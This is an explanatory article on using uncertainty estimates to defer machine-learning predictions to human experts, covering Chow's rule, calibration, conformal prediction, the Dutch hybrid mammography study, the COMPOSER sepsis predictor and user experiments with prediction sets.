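# Using uncertainty estimates to call in human experts and update deployed AI models

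## Uncertainty, deferral and model updates: the basic ideas

A machine-learning model is a program that has learned from examples to predict something, such as whether a patient has a disease or which digit someone wrote on an envelope. Most models return an answer for every input, even when they are likely to be wrong. One remedy is deferral, in which the system hands a doubtful case to a person instead of acting on the model's prediction. The idea goes back at least to Chow (1957), who treated character recognition as a problem of statistical decision, with a weight for each kind of error, for each correct reading and for each refusal to read. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) attribute the recent revival of interest to the spread of applications, some of them in fields such as medicine and engineering where a wrong prediction can do serious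 harm.

A machine that sorts letters by their handwritten postcodes might give one digit a 55% probability of being a 1 and a 40% probability of being a 7. These probabilities are too close, so the machine holds the letter back and shows a clerk a picture of the postcode. The clerk types 7, and the letter goes to the right town. The engineers may then discard the clerk's answer or add it to the training examples for the next version of the machine, which may then read such digits without help. The loop therefore has three steps, the last of which is optional: the system flags an uncertain prediction, a person answers, and the answer is used to update the system.

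*Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a hospital version. A clinician receives the model's prediction with an uncertainty estimate and designs a treatment. Staff record the outcome, which is added to the records used in the next round of analysis. Engineers periodically replace the deployed model when a newer one performs better. The clinician sees every prediction, whereas the sorting machine's clerk sees only the doubtful ones.

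### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

A handwritten digit can be hard to read because some writers would intend the same mark as a 1 and others as a 7. Statisticians call this aleatoric uncertainty. A digit can also be hard to read because the writer learned abroad to write a 1 in a way that never appeared in the training examples. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". Someone who knows no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but can look up the word in a dictionary, while no source can tell them in advance how the coin will land.

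New labels shrink only the epistemic part of uncertainty. If clerks label a thousand more ambiguous strokes, near-identical pictures come back with different answers. The model learns at best that the odds are, say, 60 to 40, and the next stroke is as ambiguous as before. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) explains that epistemic uncertainty can be reduced because many possible models fit the existing examples but disagree about regions where there are none, and each new label from such a region rules some of them out. A team that picks cases for labelling by their total uncertainty may therefore spend money on cases that will stay ambiguous.

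The division between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is not clean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that it depends on the setting. If the sorting machine receives the town's name as well as the postcode, many ambiguous digits stop being ambiguous. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) similarly notes that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge. This matters for deferral because the clerk can read the town's name, so a digit that the model could not settle with any amount of training may be easy for the clerk. Also, more data will not fix some errors that a different model would. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a model that can only draw a straight boundary between two classes when the true boundary is curved.

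### Putting a number on doubt

A classifier normally ends in a step called softmax, which turns its raw scores into one probability per class, adding up to 1. The simplest uncertainty estimate is 1 minus the largest of these. Entropy uses all of them:

H = −Σ p · log₂ p

where the sum runs over the classes. An even split between two digits has an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split about 0.47 and a certain answer 0. Entropy can separate cases that the largest probability cannot. If one digit has 50% and another has the remaining 50%, the entropy is 1 bit; if one class has 50% and ten others have 5% each, it is about 2.7, though the top probability is the same.

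Both figures come from a single model, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that ordinary training gives a network probabilities without any indication of how much to trust them. To estimate the epistemic part, engineers can train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different starting points or different samples of the data, and see whether they agree. They average the members' probabilities and take the entropy of that average, which gives the total uncertainty. Averaging the members' individual entropies gives the aleatoric part, and subtracting this from the total gives the epistemic part.

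Suppose every member of an ensemble gives a digit 50% for 1 and 50% for 7. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric, because the members agree that the digit is ambiguous. Now suppose half the members give 99% for 1 and the other half 99% for 7. The average is again 50/50 and the total again 1 bit, but each member's own entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the other 0.92 bits are epistemic and a label for this digit would help.

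Monte Carlo dropout gets a similar spread of answers from one network. Dropout switches off random parts of the network at each training step. If engineers leave it on after training and run the same input fifty times, they can treat the fifty slightly different predictions as an ensemble. But neither method cleanly separates the two kinds of uncertainty, and Mucsányi and colleagues call disentangling them an open research topic.

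### Calibration

A confidence of 95% is useful for deciding whom to ask only if it reflects how likely the prediction is to be right. Mucsányi and colleagues state the usual requirement that the confidence should equal the actual probability that the prediction is right. This agreement is called calibration. The table below shows two invented models that each make 1,000 predictions with the same spread of stated confidence.

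| Stated confidence | Predictions | Right, model A | Right, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 500 | 495 (99%) | 460 (92%) |
| 95% | 200 | 190 (95%) | 170 (85%) |
| 80% | 200 | 160 (80%) | 150 (75%) |
| 60% | 100 | 60 (60%) | 58 (58%) |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. Model B is overconfident, especially near the top of the scale, where its predictions are most likely to go unchecked. Its ranking is still sound, since higher confidence goes with higher accuracy. A clinic that can review exactly 100 cases a day needs only this ranking, because it can take the 100 least confident cases whatever their confidence values. Hendrickx and colleagues observe that an accurate ranking often suffices. Calibration becomes necessary when someone wants to set the threshold by weighing costs.

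### When a review is worth its price

Suppose a wrong answer costs 50, a review by an expert costs 5, and the expert is always right. Let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong. Acting on the answer then costs 50p on average, and deferring costs 5 whatever happens. Deferral is cheaper when

50p > 5, that is, when p > 10%.

This is Chow's rule applied to specific numbers. In the general form given by *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023), a system should decline to answer when its largest class probability is at most 1 minus the cost of declining, with that cost expressed as a fraction of the cost of an error. Here the fraction is 5/50, so the threshold is a confidence of 90%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the model's probability only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold, so 0.91 and 0.96 lead to the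 same decision.

Experts also make mistakes. If this one errs 5% of the time, a deferral costs the fee of 5 plus an expected loss of 2.5 (5% of 50), so deferring is worthwhile only when 50p > 7.5, or p > 15%. A less reliable expert means fewer deferrals. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the general rule that a model should defer to a second model when the second's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the cost of asking. The same arithmetic applies when deferring to a person. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves that if reviews are free, the best policy is to keep the model's answer whenever its top probability is at least the best expert's chance of being right. In this example, that would lower the threshold for deferral to p > 5%.

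The expert's 5% is an average, though, and experts also find some cases harder than others. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) argues that a system should defer when a case is ambiguous in a way that favours the expert, not whenever it is ambiguous. Learning to defer, the approach used in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), estimates that advantage for each case.

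Choosing a threshold involves a trade-off between a higher automation rate (the share of cases the system decides without a person) and fewer uncaught errors. The results below are for the 1,000 cases with model A, the original costs and an expert who is always right.

| Defer when the chance of error exceeds | Automation rate | Errors among automated cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (never defer) | 100% | 95 (9.5%) | 4,750 |
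| 30% | 90% | 55 (6.1%) | 3,250 |
| 10% | 70% | 15 (2.1%) | 2,250 |
| 3% | 50% | 5 (1.0%) | 2,750 |
| (always defer) | 0% | 0 | 5,000 |

Chow's rule picks the row with the lowest cost. Researchers usually draw the same information as a curve of accuracy or error against the share of rejected cases. An organisation that cannot assign a cost to an error can use the curve to see how many more reviews each extra point of accuracy requires. The curve describes the test data, so it is a fair guide only if those data resemble the cases the system will handle in use.

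Because model B is poorly calibrated, the rule lets through 70 of its errors, compared with 15 for model A. The rule defers the same 300 cases for both models because their stated confidences are the same. Model B's 200 predictions at 95% confidence should also have been deferred, since their real error rate is 15%, well above the cut-off. Acting on them costs 1,500, while reviewing them would have cost 1,000. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

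### Conformal prediction

Another response to untrustworthy probabilities is to check the model against cases with known answers and adjust for what one finds. Conformal prediction does this and returns a prediction set, a list of candidate answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the technique needs no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give the standard recipe. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, it runs like this:

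1. Set aside 99 labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Run the model on each and compute a score: 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label. A true 7 to which the model gave 40% scores 0.6.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90, rounding up if the product is not whole. Suppose this 90th smallest score is 0.85.
4. For a new case, include every label whose score would be 0.85 or less, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%.

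The digit with probabilities of 55% for 1 and 40% for 7 gets the set {1, 7}, while a clean 3 with a probability of 98% gets {3}.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are sorted together. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90 places, and whenever it does, the set contains the true label. This holds even for a bad model, but the sets will be long and useless.

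A set with several labels makes a natural trigger for deferral, but the 90% applies to all sets together and not to the one-label sets on which the system would act alone. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, work out the difference for two-class problems. A set with both labels is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the error rate of the one-label sets is

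(target error rate − share of empty sets) / share of one-label sets.

With a 10% target error rate, no empty sets and 40% one-label sets, a quarter of the answers given without a person are wrong. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues find that earlier papers used incorrect formulas to calculate this share.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, so any particular set may give somewhat more or less than 90%. Angelopoulos and Bates put the usual range at 88% to 92% with 1,000 calibration cases, and their formula gives a standard deviation of about three percentage points with 99 cases. The guarantee averages over kinds of case too, so all the errors may fall on one group of patients while the overall figure holds, unless engineers calibrate each group separately.

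The counting argument depends most on new cases resembling the calibration cases. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a model for medical scans whose calibration set was half infants and half adults, used in a hospital where 95% of patients are adults. Suppose the model's prediction sets contain the right diagnosis for 98% of infants and 82% of adults. The average is 90% on the calibration set but about 83% in the hospital, with no warning of the drop. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build and calibrate the model and the data it receives in use. If only the mix of patients has changed, engineers can restore the guarantee by giving more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the new population. If the same scan now points to a different diagnosis, reweighting does not help and they need new labels.

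### What a human answer can change

Once the clerk has typed 7, the answer can act on the system in several ways, alone or in combination.

- It can correct one output. The letter reaches the right town and the machine stays as it was.
- It can join a retraining set, from which engineers later train a new version.
- It can update the model at once, so that the next letter already meets slightly different weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts).
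- It can change a threshold or a rule. If clerks confirm nearly every doubtful 3, a supervisor may let the machine accept 3s at a lower confidence.
- The system can store it as memory, keeping the picture and the answer and looking them up when a similar digit arrives. The weights stay fixed.

Only retraining and immediate updating are model updates in the strict sense. Both make the old conformal cut-off out of date, because it was computed from the old model's scores. When Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues simulated a system that learned the true labels in batches, they added 100 training examples at a time and drew a fresh calibration set of 300 for each new model. A calibration set drawn only from deferred cases would consist of hard ones and would not resemble the full stream of cases the system receives. Abroshan and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty estimates to decide when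 to retrain, since widening confidence intervals are a sign that the inputs have changed and that retraining may be due.

### Confident errors

All of this depends on the model's errors coming with high uncertainty, and some do not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two photographs that EfficientNet, a well-known image classifier, got wrong. It labelled one "typewriter keyboard" with a probability of 83% and the other "stone wall" with 88%. If the system sent a person every image with an estimated chance of error above 10%, it would have sent both. With a cut-off of 15%, it would have accepted the "stone wall" label, and with 20% it would have accepted both. An error made with a probability of 99.9% would pass any cut-off that lets the system handle many cases without a person.

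Such confident errors occur because most classifiers learn how inputs relate to labels but not how common an input is. As Hendrickx and colleagues explain, they therefore cannot detect that a case is unlike their training data. The sorting machine must divide its 100% among ten digits even if the mark on the envelope is a letter. An ensemble helps when its members' predictions for the mark differ. If the members all learned the same wrong shortcut, their predictions will agree and the epistemic estimate will be close to zero.

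When a model is retrained on the cases it defers to experts, a confident error produces a wrong answer that nobody reviews, so no corrected label is added to the training data. Retraining on deferred cases can continue for years without correcting such an error. Remedies such as spot checks therefore involve reviewing cases where the model was confident.

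## Medical AI that withholds unsure predictions: mammograms and sepsis alerts

Two radiologists read every mammogram in the Dutch breast-screening programme, and they find cancer in about seven of every thousand. Because most of the exams show no cancer, reading them is an obvious candidate for automation. *AI Should Read Mammograms Only When Confident* (Verboom, Kroes and colleagues, *Radiology*, August 2025) tested letting a model decide alone on exams where its uncertainty estimate is low, while two radiologists read the rest.

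### How the Dutch system divides the exams

*AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, HealthManagement's summary of the study, describes a model that marks suspicious regions, scores each with a neural network, and combines the results into a probability of malignancy for the whole exam, on a scale from 1 to 100. The model also produces an uncertainty estimate. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, two radiologists read the exam whatever its malignancy score. Otherwise, the malignancy score alone determines whether the clinic recalls the woman for further tests or tells her the result is normal.

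*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which owns the journal, describes a dataset of 41,469 exams of 15,522 women. A screening unit in Utrecht took the images between 2003 and 2018. The exams included 332 cancers that radiologists caught at screening and 34 interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The researchers split the women into two equal groups, set both thresholds on one and tested the strategy on the other. They looked for the thresholds that sent the fewest exams to radiologists while finding at least as many cancers as double reading and recalling no more women.

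The researchers tried eight uncertainty measures. Some used Monte Carlo dropout, and others used the probability output directly. They computed the measures from either the most suspicious region or all the suspicious regions together. Three measures let the model take over some exams without worsening the results. The best was the entropy of the mean malignancy score for the most suspicious region. In an interview for AJMC's *Uncertainty Metrics in AI-Assisted Mammograms Screenings* (2025), Verboom said the team had expected the measures that covered all regions to do better.

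With this measure, radiologists still had to read 61.9% of the exams. The table compares the strategy with ordinary double reading and with two simpler uses of the same model.

| Strategy | Exams read by radiologists | Cancers found per 1,000 exams | Recalls per 1,000 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading of every exam | 100% | 6.7 | 23.9 |
| Model decides when uncertainty is low | 61.9% | 6.6 | 23.6 |
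| Model clears exams with low malignancy scores | 91.1% | about the same as double reading | about the same as double reading |
| Model decides every exam | 0% | about the same as double reading | 52.8 |

Without any radiologists, the model could match their cancer detection only by recalling more than twice as many women. The strategy that used uncertainty avoided this because the model was much more accurate on the exams it didn't pass to radiologists. RSNA reports an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.96 for the low-uncertainty exams and 0.87 for the others. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen exam with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen exam without.

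The model also came closer to matching radiologists on exams where its uncertainty was low. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload, Maintain Performance* reports that double reading by radiologists caught 72.3% of cancers across all exams, while the model caught 61.6% at the same false-alarm rate. On the low-uncertainty exams, the radiologists caught 88.9% and the model caught 85.4%.

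These figures also imply that the radiologists caught only about 61% of the cancers in the exams the system would have sent them. Verboom confirmed to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams where the model was uncertain (Allegretto, *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*). Younger women with dense breasts, whose mammograms are harder to read, were more likely to have such exams. Sending these exams to radiologists still helps, because the model does worse on them than the radiologists do.

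### Uncertainty and suspicion

Many screening tools give only a suspicion score, which can be mistaken for a measure of confidence. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is low when the predicted probability of cancer is near 0% or 100% and high in the middle. A region with a 2% chance of cancer and one with a 98% chance both have an entropy of about 0.14 bits, though they sit at opposite ends of a suspicion ranking. A system that sorts by suspicion clears the bottom of the ranking and sends the top to radiologists. The Dutch system instead clears exams near the bottom, recalls women near the top and sends the middle to radiologists.

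Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, simulated sorting exams by suspicion alone. They ran Transpara, a commercial system, on 122,969 exams from the Norwegian screening programme, each of which two radiologists had already read. Transpara scores exams from 1 to 10 and aims to put about a tenth of them at each score, so a 5 means that an exam ranks near the middle. The score is neither a probability of cancer nor a measure of how far to trust the ranking. The researchers simulated 11 ways of combining the scores with human readers, including these three, which clear low-scoring exams automatically and send the rest for double reading.

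| Scores cleared without a radiologist | Reduction in readings | Screen-detected cancers kept | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (double reading) | 0% | 752 of 752 | 3.2% |
| 1–5 | 50% | 735 of 752 | 2.6% |
| 1–7 | 70% | 719 of 752 | 2.1% |
| 1–9 | 90% | 653 of 752 | 1.2% |

Clearing half the exams would have missed 17 cancers, and clearing nine-tenths would have missed 99. When the researchers used Transpara alone to select recalls, at the same recall rate as the radiologists, it detected only 555 of the 752 cancers. A more cautious option had one radiologist read the exams scored 1 to 5 and two read the others. It reduced the number of readings by only a quarter but missed just five cancers.

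The Norwegian scheme saved half the readings, but a similar one in Utrecht saved less than a tenth, so the Dutch comparison should be interpreted cautiously. The two studies used different models and differed in how many missed cancers they tolerated. A scheme that only clears exams can't find cancers that the radiologists would have overlooked. If the target is to find at least as many cancers as double reading, such a scheme fails as soon as it clears one cancer that the radiologists would have caught. The Dutch system can offset a missed cancer because the model also recalls women itself, and these may include a woman with cancer whom both radiologists would have sent home. Some of its advantage over sorting by score may therefore come from letting the model recall women rather than from measuring uncertainty.

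Sorting exams by suspicion also gives radiologists a higher proportion of exams with cancer. If they read only the Norwegian exams with a score of 10, about one in 19 would contain a cancer that screening detected, compared with one in 164 when they read everything. Splitting the Dutch exams by uncertainty barely changes the proportion. *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports a cancer rate of 8.6 per 1,000 in the uncertain exams and 9.8 per 1,000 in the certain ones.

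### The cancer in a low-uncertainty exam

The strategy would have missed one cancer that the radiologists found at screening. The patient was a 52-year-old woman with small calcium deposits in her right breast. According to RSNA, the model gave her a malignancy score of 30, too low for a recall, and an uncertainty of 0.57, low enough for the model to decide alone. The first radiologist also saw nothing wrong. The second considered the breast suspicious, and the programme's arbitration upheld that view. The woman was diagnosed with ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that has not spread beyond the milk ducts.

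Going by malignancy scores alone, the model would also have missed invasive cancers in two women, aged 67 and 63, whose exams scored 40 and 44. Their uncertainties of 0.86 and 0.98 were high enough to send the exams to radiologists, so the system would have caught both cancers. As the three cases show, the uncertainty measure catches cancers that the model scores near the middle of the range, but a cancer scored well below the middle passes as a normal exam. Verboom says in the release that the malignancy score is not always a good guide to certainty, because deep neural networks tend to be overconfident. Entropy computed from such scores can therefore understate the model's uncertainty.

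The estimate measures doubt about how to classify a region, but not about whether the region detector, an earlier stage of the model, found the right regions. If the detector misses a tumour, the uncertainty of the other regions does not reveal the miss. The researchers judged this omission acceptable because they had set the detector to be highly sensitive.

These errors were easy to count because the study was retrospective and radiologists had already read every exam. In a working programme, nobody would read the 38% of exams that the model kept. A cancer missed in one of them would be found only if the woman developed symptoms or a later screening caught it.

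### Reading time, recalls and trials

Radiologists' workload may fall by less than the 38% cut in exams, because difficult exams probably take longer than average to read. The researchers did not measure reading time. Larsen and colleagues make the same reservation about their own figures. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew that the model was unsure about every exam they were given. All the Dutch images came from a single screening unit and a single manufacturer's machines, and the results may not carry over to digital breast tomosynthesis, a newer technique that builds a layered image of the breast. In the interview with AJMC, Verboom said the numbers would probably differ in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

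The model would have made 19% of the recalls without a radiologist. Verboom pointed out in the same interview that this makes it harder to explain to a woman why the clinic has called her back. AJMC's *AI-Assisted Mammography Practical Applications* quotes the researchers' suggestion that the model instead decide alone only on exams with both a low malignancy score and low uncertainty. This would add little to radiologists' work, because the model decides about 381 of every 1,000 exams and recalls only four or five of those. Without the recalls, it would still decide more than 37% of the exams.

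The prospective evidence published in 2026 concerns suspicion scores. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study by Elías-Cabot and colleagues with 31,301 women, in which the system removed two-thirds of exams from radiologists' reading workload. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, which appears to describe the same study, reports that Transpara cleared exams scored 1 to 7, while two radiologists read those scored 8 to 10 with the software's help. Every woman's exam also went through ordinary double reading without AI, so the researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women. The study is much stronger evidence than a simulation on old images that a programme can leave low-risk exams unread, but it does not test whether an uncertainty estimate picks the right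 exams to leave. Verboom told Allegretto that her team was planning a prospective study of its own approach.

### COMPOSER: a sepsis predictor that rejects unfamiliar patients

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs and can kill within days. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals use software that monitors patients' records and alerts staff to those at risk. This software tends to raise many false alarms, and it can fail in a new hospital where staff measure different things at different times. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system developed at the University of California San Diego. Before making a prediction, COMPOSER checks whether the patient resembles those in its training data.

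Every hour, COMPOSER takes in 40 items from the patient's record, such as heart rate, temperature and laboratory results. Its first part gives less weight to older measurements. Before training, a day-old result counts about 54% as much as a fresh one, and training then adjusts how quickly the weight falls for each kind of measurement. The network compresses these inputs into a short list of numbers that represents the patient's state in that hour.

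The second part carries out the check, a form of conformal prediction that tests the input instead of listing candidate answers. It holds two reference sets drawn from the training data, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without, and the developers chose them partly to exclude records with too much missing data. For each set, COMPOSER measures how much the new patient's numbers differ from those of the examples and calculates

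p = (examples at least as unusual as the new patient) / (all examples in the set).

Suppose each set has 1,000 examples, and 30 of the sepsis examples and 20 of the others are at least as unusual as the new patient. The two values of p are then 3% and 2%. Both are below the 5% cut-off, so COMPOSER labels that hour "indeterminate" and makes no prediction. If either value had been above 5%, the data would have gone on to the third part, which estimates the risk of sepsis.

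COMPOSER can therefore make a prediction for a patient whose risk is close to the alarm threshold, as long as the data look familiar. The mammography system would treat such a case as uncertain. COMPOSER instead withholds predictions for patients with unusual combinations of results, faulty entries or large gaps in their records. Shashikumar and colleagues were particularly concerned about the gaps, because missing measurements can produce a low risk score and falsely reassure staff about a patient without obvious symptoms.

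### What the 2021 validation found

The researchers tested COMPOSER on records from emergency departments and intensive care units at UCSD and Emory University Hospital. Together, the test and training data covered 515,720 patients. COMPOSER withheld a prediction for roughly 20% of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis and 8% of those from patients with it. The lower rate for septic patients matters because a system that withheld predictions mainly from them would be dangerous. Typically, only about 1% of septic patients had every reading rejected during the period when a warning would have been useful.

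At Emory, COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than a plain neural network with the same number of inputs. In intensive care, the rate fell from 0.296 to 0.043 per patient per hour, or from about six an hour to fewer than one in a 20-bed unit. In the emergency department, it fell from 0.172 to 0.038. The researchers credit the indeterminate label with the reduction, but the plain network also lacked COMPOSER's weighting of old measurements, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of withholding predictions. A fairer test would compare COMPOSER with and without the indeterminate label.

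Results against a commercial sepsis model already in use at UCSD were more mixed. In intensive care, COMPOSER's false-alarm rate was 0.029, compared with 0.132 for the commercial model. In the emergency department, the rates were almost the same (0.047 for COMPOSER and 0.05 for the commercial model), and a larger share of the commercial model's alarms were correct (36% versus 21%). COMPOSER was better there at ranking patients by risk, and it warned earlier, a median of 2.1 hours before the first antibiotic order, compared with 0.6 hours for the commercial model.

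### Deaths before and after the alert

Few sepsis models are tested for their effect on patients' outcomes, according to *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, an editorial about COMPOSER. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) tested COMPOSER's effect in two UCSD emergency departments, in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*. When COMPOSER predicted sepsis, it alerted the patient's nurse. The study included 6,217 adults with sepsis and compared the 705 days before the alert went live with the 145 days after.

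The share of sepsis patients who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected without the alert (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5 points). This was a relative fall of 17%, which implies an expected death rate of about 11%. The share of patients who received the full set of recommended early treatments was also 5 percentage points higher. The researchers estimated what would have happened without the alert by fitting a statistical model to the earlier period, projecting it forward and adjusting for differences between the patients.

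Such a projection depends on the adjustments accounting for everything else that changed. The period with the alert ran from early December 2022 to the end of April 2023, so it included no summer, while the earlier period covered nearly two full years. Any change in staffing or treatment that began while the alert was in use could also have affected the death rate.

Even if the alert caused the whole improvement, the study could not show that withholding predictions contributed to it, because the departments went from having no COMPOSER alert to having the complete system. Nurses may have responded faster because the conformal check had removed many false alarms and they took the remaining ones seriously. Or a version with the risk predictions but no check might have saved as many lives. To separate these explanations, a hospital would have to randomly assign patients or departments to COMPOSER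 with or without the check.

### Who gets the doubtful case

Two radiologists look at each uncertain mammogram and must reach a decision, but no one is assigned to review an hour that COMPOSER marks as indeterminate. Shashikumar and colleagues designed COMPOSER as a notification-only tool, so no alarm sounds when it withholds a prediction or when it predicts a low risk. A nurse who relies on the alerts cannot tell whether COMPOSER found a low risk or could not assess the patient, so the false reassurance that worried the researchers can persist.

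The researchers acknowledge that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate patient differently from one with a low risk score. They suggest sorting these cases by cause, so that a record with many gaps might prompt a recommendation to order more laboratory tests. This would turn a withheld prediction into a request for help that a particular person could answer. Without such a request, withholding a prediction takes no staff time but brings in no new information about the patient. The safeguard is ordinary care, in which doctors and nurses look for sepsis whether or not the software raises an alarm.

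Neither the mammography study nor the 2021 validation of COMPOSER used clinicians' answers to update the model. The Dutch researchers set their thresholds on half the data and kept them fixed for the other half, and the radiologists' decisions were years old. Shashikumar and colleagues froze COMPOSER after training. They propose that hospitals track how often it returns "indeterminate" each week or month and carry out a planned update, such as further training on local patients, when the rate rises. In the deployment study, Boussina and colleagues tested how the alert affected patient care.

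If the Dutch programme retrained its model on the exams the model deferred, it would have to allow for slow and uneven feedback. A biopsy can confirm a cancer within weeks of a recall, but an interval cancer may take up to two years to appear. No radiologist would have read the exams that the model cleared alone, so the programme would also need to spot-check them.

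## Experiments on showing uncertainty to the people who decide

The Dutch mammography system uses its uncertainty estimate to choose who reads an exam. Other systems leave every decision to the user and show how uncertain the model is. They may display a percentage, a prediction set or a verbal hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." next to the model's advice, or replace doubtful advice with a notice that the model has withheld it.

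Showing uncertainty can make people more cautious, but this helps only if the advice they reject is mostly wrong. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. If a warning leads users to reject ten of the wrong answers and ten of the right ones, they fix ten errors and make ten new ones. Researchers call accepting wrong advice over-reliance and rejecting right advice under-reliance, and a useful experiment measures both.

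### Prediction sets and fixed lists

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people recruited online. Each person did one of three tasks. Some named the object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing from 20 objects. Some picked one of ten emotions for a Reddit comment. The rest sorted a name from a Wikipedia sentence into one of 20 types, such as athlete or company. People received either no help, the model's three likeliest answers, or a conformal prediction set, which is a list of answers that grew longer when the model's uncertainty was higher. The researchers matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer about equally often. People could also choose an answer that was not on the list.

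The table gives gains in accuracy as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Average length of prediction set | Gain from sets over no help | Gain from sets over three-item lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.68 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
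| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.49 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 91.1% | 1.82 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

All six gains were statistically significant. In the emotion task, people with prediction sets got 59.1% right, compared with 55.4% for people with three-item lists. People were clearly faster with prediction sets only in the name task.

The prediction sets were shorter than the fixed lists and also varied in length, so the trial cannot fully separate the benefit of a short list from the benefit of knowing how unsure the model was. The gain was largest when the set contained a single label. Cresswell and colleagues then gave 50 new people longer sets for the emotion task, averaging 2.77 labels, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People did about as well as before on sets of any given length, but fewer of the sets had only one label. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from showing people when they can follow the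 model.

Participants also saw the right answer after every response, which few users of a deployed system do, so they had a chance to learn when to trust the prediction sets. On the emotion and name tasks, using the model's top answer alone would have led to fewer errors than people made with its sets. When the model was poor at recognising a particular object, such as a bandage or a battery, its sets tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

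No group in the trial saw a single answer with a percentage. Babbar, Bhatt and Weller had earlier compared prediction sets with single answers, but Cresswell and colleagues object that the experimenters hand-picked images on which the single answer was wrong or the sets were small. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) concludes that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty. It also points out that the best way to use a set is not well defined. A doctor given a set of two diagnoses, for example, cannot see which one the model rates as more likely.

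### Restricting users to the set

A system can also forbid answers outside the prediction set. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) compared a version that offered only the labels in the set with one that added an "Other" button, which let people choose any label. The study's 2,751 participants made 194,407 judgements about photographs blurred by digital noise, with 16 possible labels such as dog, oven and truck. People working alone got 76.0% right, and the model got 84.8%.

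Users who had to choose from the set did better across the whole range of competitive settings, even though they were bound to be wrong whenever the set omitted the right label. To explain this, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez looked at people who had the "Other" button. They counted fewer cases in which the person found a right label that the set omitted than cases in which the set contained the right label and the person got it wrong. But the second count includes people who picked a wrong label from inside the set, which the restriction would not have prevented. The counts are therefore consistent with people abandoning good sets too often, but don't prove it.

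In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people chose from the prediction set in 95%, 92% and 99% of cases on the three tasks, while the stated chance that the set contained the right answer was 94%, 92% and 98%. People chose outside the set about as often as they should have, but not necessarily when the set lacked the right answer, which is the only time doing so could help.

Restricting users to the labels in a system's prediction sets can also cause errors that a higher average accuracy hides. Suppose a user working alone labels 760 of 1,000 images correctly. The prediction sets omit the right label for 100 images, 60 of which the user would have got right alone. If the sets raise the user's score on the other 900 images from 700 to 850, the total rises from 760 to 850, even though the system has turned 60 right answers into wrong ones. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024),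 in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, give a method for keeping the rate of such harm below a chosen limit. Using data from two user studies, they find a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm.

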